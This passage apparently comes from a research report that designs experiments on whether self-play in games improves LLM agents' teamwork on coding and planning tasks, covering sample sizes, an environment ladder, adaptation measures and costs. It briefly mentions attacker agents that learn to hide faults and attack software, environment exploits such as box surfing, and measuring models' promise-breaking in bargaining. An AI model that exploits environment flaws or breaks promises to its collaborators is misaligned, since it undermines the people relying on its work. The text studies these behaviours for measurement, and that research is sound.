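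Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and their data give a rough value for σ², the variance due to luck. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies σ² ≈ 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, so luck mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task.

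For success rates of 40% to 45%, σ² and the variance due to difficulty would then each be about 0.12. If the two arms' true success rates on each task have a correlation of 0.9, ω² is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.024. For D, ω² is about twice that, or 0.048. The table shows how many tasks each comparison needs.

| To detect | Different tasks | Same tasks, one attempt | Same tasks, five attempts |
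|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference between two arms | 1,530 | 830 | 230 |
| A D of 5 points | about 3,000 | 1,660 | 450 |

Repeated attempts help so much because much of the noise comes from random variation between attempts at the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. The table assumes that tasks are independent, but several issues from one software project may all favour the same arm. The experiment therefore needs tasks from many projects, and its error bars should be clustered by project.

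A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove luck from the results, because this changes the model's behaviour. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied at temperature zero, and that one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### How many times to train each arm

Testing on more tasks can't make up for training only one model per arm. Two training runs with the same recipe can produce different models, so even a precise comparison of two models may be weak evidence about their recipes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises against using a single run to claim a two-point gain from reinforcement learning.

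In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers trained three models with each of two rewards. Results differed more between runs than between rewards, and with one reward the measured effect changed sign. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that rerunning the same fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model changed the result more than any change of data or recipe the researchers tested.

If the gain from teamwork has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes

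7.84 × 2 × 3² / 5² ≈ 5.6,

or about six runs per arm. The usual correction for small samples raises this to seven. If team and solo scores each vary by 3 points independently, the gain varies by 4.2 points, and each arm needs about 12 runs.

Training may be more consistent than this. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning on code, and its models' coding scores varied between runs by 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and by 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. But those models were tested on tasks close to their training, and skills that have to carry over from games may vary more. A sensible first step is to train three models per arm and use the variation between them to decide how many more are needed.

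The noise from tasks and from training also adds up. With R runs per arm, n shared tasks and K attempts at each, the standard error of D is about

√[2 × 0.03²/R + 0.048/n + 0.48/(R × K × n)].

The terms represent variation between training runs, between tasks, and between attempts at the same task. To detect a benefit of 5 points, the standard error must be no more than about 1.8 points. With 500 tasks and five attempts at each, that takes nine runs per arm. An estimated D of zero would then have a 95% interval of about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which rules out a benefit of 5 points but not one of 3.

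The true effect may well be smaller than 5 points. Yuan and colleagues' results on exam questions allow a rough estimate. In debates, Qwen3-4B's team score was 11.7 points above its solo score before game training and 13.2 points above it afterwards, so training added only about 1.5 points to the gain from teamwork. In AutoGen, the cooperative system, training added about 1.0 point, raising the gain from 18.4 to 19.4. Different programs scored the solo and team tests, which could bias these estimates in either direction. Detecting an effect of 1.5 points would take about 11 times as many tasks and training runs as detecting one of 5 points, so a company should first decide how small a gain would still be worth paying for.

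### A ladder from a game to a software project

The method and dynamics claims concern what happens when agents adapt to one another on the real task. A game and a software project differ in many ways at once, so researchers couldn't tell from a failure in the project alone which difference caused it. They could instead build a series of environments, each changing one more of the conditions that held in hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

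| Rung | New change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | One agent hides a fault in a small program, and another has 20 steps to find it |
| 2 | Rules and moves can change | The agents work on a real project, and its tools change between rounds |
| 3 | The agents are not interchangeable | The two sides run on different models |
| 4 | No exact reward | Reviewers decide who won, instead of tests |
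| 5 | No resets | Each round starts with the code that the last one left behind |
| 6 | Little practice | The agents get a few hundred rounds in a private copy of a live repository, which receives the same bug reports as the original |

The table omits opposed interests because the agents should have them on every rung. Without them, there would be little reason to expect counter-strategies on any later rung. On each rung, researchers can also run a second version that rewards both agents when the project improves, and check whether the agents divide the labour.

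The agents also have to learn the same way on every rung. *CodeClash* found little sign of an arms race between models with fixed parameters. Running each rung once with training and once with only written notes would show whether the lack of training explains that result.

Researchers need to define a counter-strategy before the experiment starts. One side could get credit for a new strategy if its win rate rises by at least 10 percentage points and judges who don't know which rung they are seeing agree that it is doing something new. An exchange is complete when the other side changes its own method and cancels at least half of that rise. The dynamics claim holds on a rung if exchanges continue until late in training. The method claim holds if the agents also get better at repairing a separate set of bugs than agents trained for as long against frozen opponents.

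If no exchanges appear even on the bottom rung, the setup is at fault, and there is no point in testing higher rungs. Setup problems also kept some hide-and-seek runs from converging, because each update used too little data. Strategies like box surfing, which work only because of a flaw in the environment, are another warning sign, so researchers should count them separately.

Suppose exchanges stop on rung 4, where reviewers replace the tests. The cause could be the loss of the tests alone or its combination with the earlier changes. To find out, researchers can restore the tests while keeping everything else the same, and separately remove only the tests from the bottom rung. If exchanges return in the first case and stop in the second, they depend on an exact reward. Testing every combination of the five changes would take 32 environments, whereas the ladder needs six and a few checks.

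One run with no exchanges is weak evidence that exchanges are rare on that rung. If six runs produce none, up to 39% of runs could still produce one, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 10% takes 29 runs with no exchanges, which is feasible on the lower rungs but probably not at the top.

Experiments could use a series of increasingly open-ended research tasks, from a guessing game to search questions to a literature review. *Search Self-play* (2025) could provide the middle step. It trains one role to set search questions and another to answer them. The method checks the answers against outside sources, so the reward is still fairly exact even though the material is no longer limited to a game.

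Because some of these agents learn to attack software, every stage of the experiment should run without internet access or real passwords, and someone who can stop it should monitor it.

### Measuring whether agents adapt to one another

Win rates can stay at 50% throughout training whether both sides are improving together or just cycling through the same strategies. To distinguish these cases, researchers can save the agents at different stages and have late versions play against early ones. The table shows invented win rates for an attacker saved late in training.

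| Opponent | Steady progress | Going in circles |
|---|---|---|
| Late defender | 50% | 50% |
| Middle defender | 70% | 70% |
| Early defender | 85% | 30% |

Only the match against the early defender reveals the cycle. A test against recent versions alone, such as SPIRAL's comparison with the model from 16 steps earlier, could miss it.

Researchers can test whether an attacker and a defender need each other to keep improving by freezing the defender. Halfway through training, they copy both agents. In one branch both agents continue to learn, while in the other only the attacker does. Both attackers then face defenders that neither has met. If the attacker whose defender kept learning does better, the changing opponent was useful. If the two do equally well, more practice would explain the improvement. In cooperative versions, the same test can show whether an agent has learned to work with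 others or only with one partner.

The basic measure of teamwork is how much a team produces as it grows. In hide-and-seek, each extra hider added less than the one before. Experiments should also compare a team of two with two agents that learned alone, and with one agent that has twice the budget. If the team produces more than either, the agents have probably learned to work together.

Output doesn't show whether the agents specialise, so that needs its own measure. Researchers can ask how much knowing who did a job reveals about what kind of job it was:

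I = Σ P(a, j) × log₂[P(a, j) / (P(a) × P(j))].

P(a, j) is the share of all jobs that are of kind j and done by agent a, while P(a) and P(j) are the agent's and the job's overall shares. Suppose two agents together do as many repairs as tests. If one does all the repairs and the other all the tests, the mutual information I between agent and job is 1 bit. If each does half of both kinds, I is 0. If one does 80% of the repairs and 20% of the tests, and the other does the rest, I is 0.28 bits. Chance alone usually produces a value slightly above 0, so researchers should compare the result with what they get after shuffling the agents' names across the jobs. A rise in I during training is evidence of emergent specialisation if the agents were given no instructions about roles.

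### Registering forecasts before the real tasks

To test the prediction claim, researchers choose a game, a real task and a group of models with known results on both. From these results they derive two formulas for predicting success at the real task. One uses general ability and inexpensive tests, and the other also uses game results. They apply both formulas to new models and publish dated forecasts before running those models on the real task.

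Adding the game results has to improve the forecasts by a margin the researchers set in advance. Suppose that without game results, the formula gives model A's team a 55% chance of beating model B's, and that with them, it gives 70%. If A wins, the squared errors are 0.45² ≈ 0.20 without the game results and 0.30² = 0.09 with them. If B wins, they are 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and 0.70² = 0.49. Averaging these errors over many pairs of models shows whether the game results made the forecasts more accurate or only more confident.

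Registration matters because there are many games to choose from. *SocialGym* (2026) rates models on 22 social games of several kinds. GPT-4o trails GPT-5-mini by 180 points in economic games but by only 24 in hidden-role games, where their intervals overlap. Someone who already knew how the models had done on real-world tasks could pick whichever kind of game agreed with those results.

This test needs no training, but it needs about 38 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.45 between game and task. There may not be that many recent, unrelated models. Researchers could include older ones, but they should also check that the forecasts work for models from developers they left out when deriving the formulas. Otherwise, the forecasts may work only because the game results reveal which family a model belongs to.

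Researchers can use the same procedure to forecast conduct. They could count how often each model breaks a promise in a bargaining game, forecast how often it will do so in a coding team, and then test the forecast by checking the team's messages against its edits. They could also use the results from each rung of the ladder to register a forecast for the next rung up. In hide-and-seek, even the designers wrongly expected the hiders to build forts around the food, so these forecasts would be a real test of how well people can reason from one environment to the next.

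### Scoring work that no program can check

Software tests can show whether a bug is fixed, but not whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Where tests fall short, at least two experts should compare each pair of outputs without knowing which arm of the experiment produced them. Researchers can better measure how maintainable code is by giving the finished code to a new programmer and recording how long it takes to add a feature. To evaluate planning, they can use decisions whose results will be known within a few months.

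Expert time is expensive, so researchers will probably want a language model to judge most of the work. An imperfect judge makes differences between arms look smaller. Suppose it accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If two arms produce good plans 40% and 45% of the time, the judge will accept 48% and 51.5% of their plans, so a 5-point difference shrinks to 3.5. Detecting it takes about 3,200 plans per arm instead of 1,530.

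Unequal errors are worse because they can create a false difference between arms. Models that have practised bargaining may write more persuasively. If the judge accepted 25% of their bad plans but only 20% of the other arm's, the game-trained arm would seem 3 points better when both were equally good. Testing more plans wouldn't remove this bias, so experts need to check a sample from each arm and measure the judge's errors separately.

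The models may also have read about the tasks during training. In the skill experiment, this affects every arm about equally because they all start with the same knowledge. Tasks that every arm can answer from memory are still useless for comparing them. In the prediction experiment, a model might score well just because it has seen the solutions. Both experiments should use tasks written after the models' training data ends, along with unpublished games.

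### What it would cost and which parts already exist

With nine runs in each of the three trained arms, the skill experiment produces 27 trained models, plus the untrained one. Each model attempts 500 tasks five times alone and five times in a team, for 140,000 attempts in total. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, the tests would take about 60 billion tokens, or 180 billion if every attempt had three times the budget. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, they would cost $12,000 to $36,000.

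Training would probably cost more. Yuan and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter models on one server with eight H100 processors, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs much more computation per step. They released their code and trained models, so a research group could start with a smaller version of the experiment that uses exam questions and adds the missing practice arm.

Existing benchmarks cover the software tasks best. *CooperBench* has 652 tasks and already compares pairs of agents with a single agent, although a small model might fail nearly all the tasks. SWE-bench-Live could supply more recent issues, which are less likely to be in the models' training data. *PaperBench* could provide research tasks with a clear target, but reproducing a paper doesn't test whether an agent can choose a good question. The largest gap is in planning, because the war games discussed earlier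 lack a reliable score. Researchers would probably have to write new tasks, such as planning a city's water supply in a simulator whose details the agents can't see.

*MARSHAL* comes closest to the skill experiment but had no practice arm, while *GameSmith* compared games with other practice but tested no teams. Neither *SPIRAL* nor *Stratagem* combined a practice arm with team tests, though other groups may have. Wei and colleagues' bug-repair task resembles rung 2 of the ladder because it uses real projects with exact tests and resets. Their comparison with a fixed set of bugs is also a partial test of freezing one side. *CivWorldBench* compared game scores with forecasting results that were already public, so a registered version could start with the same game and the next models released.
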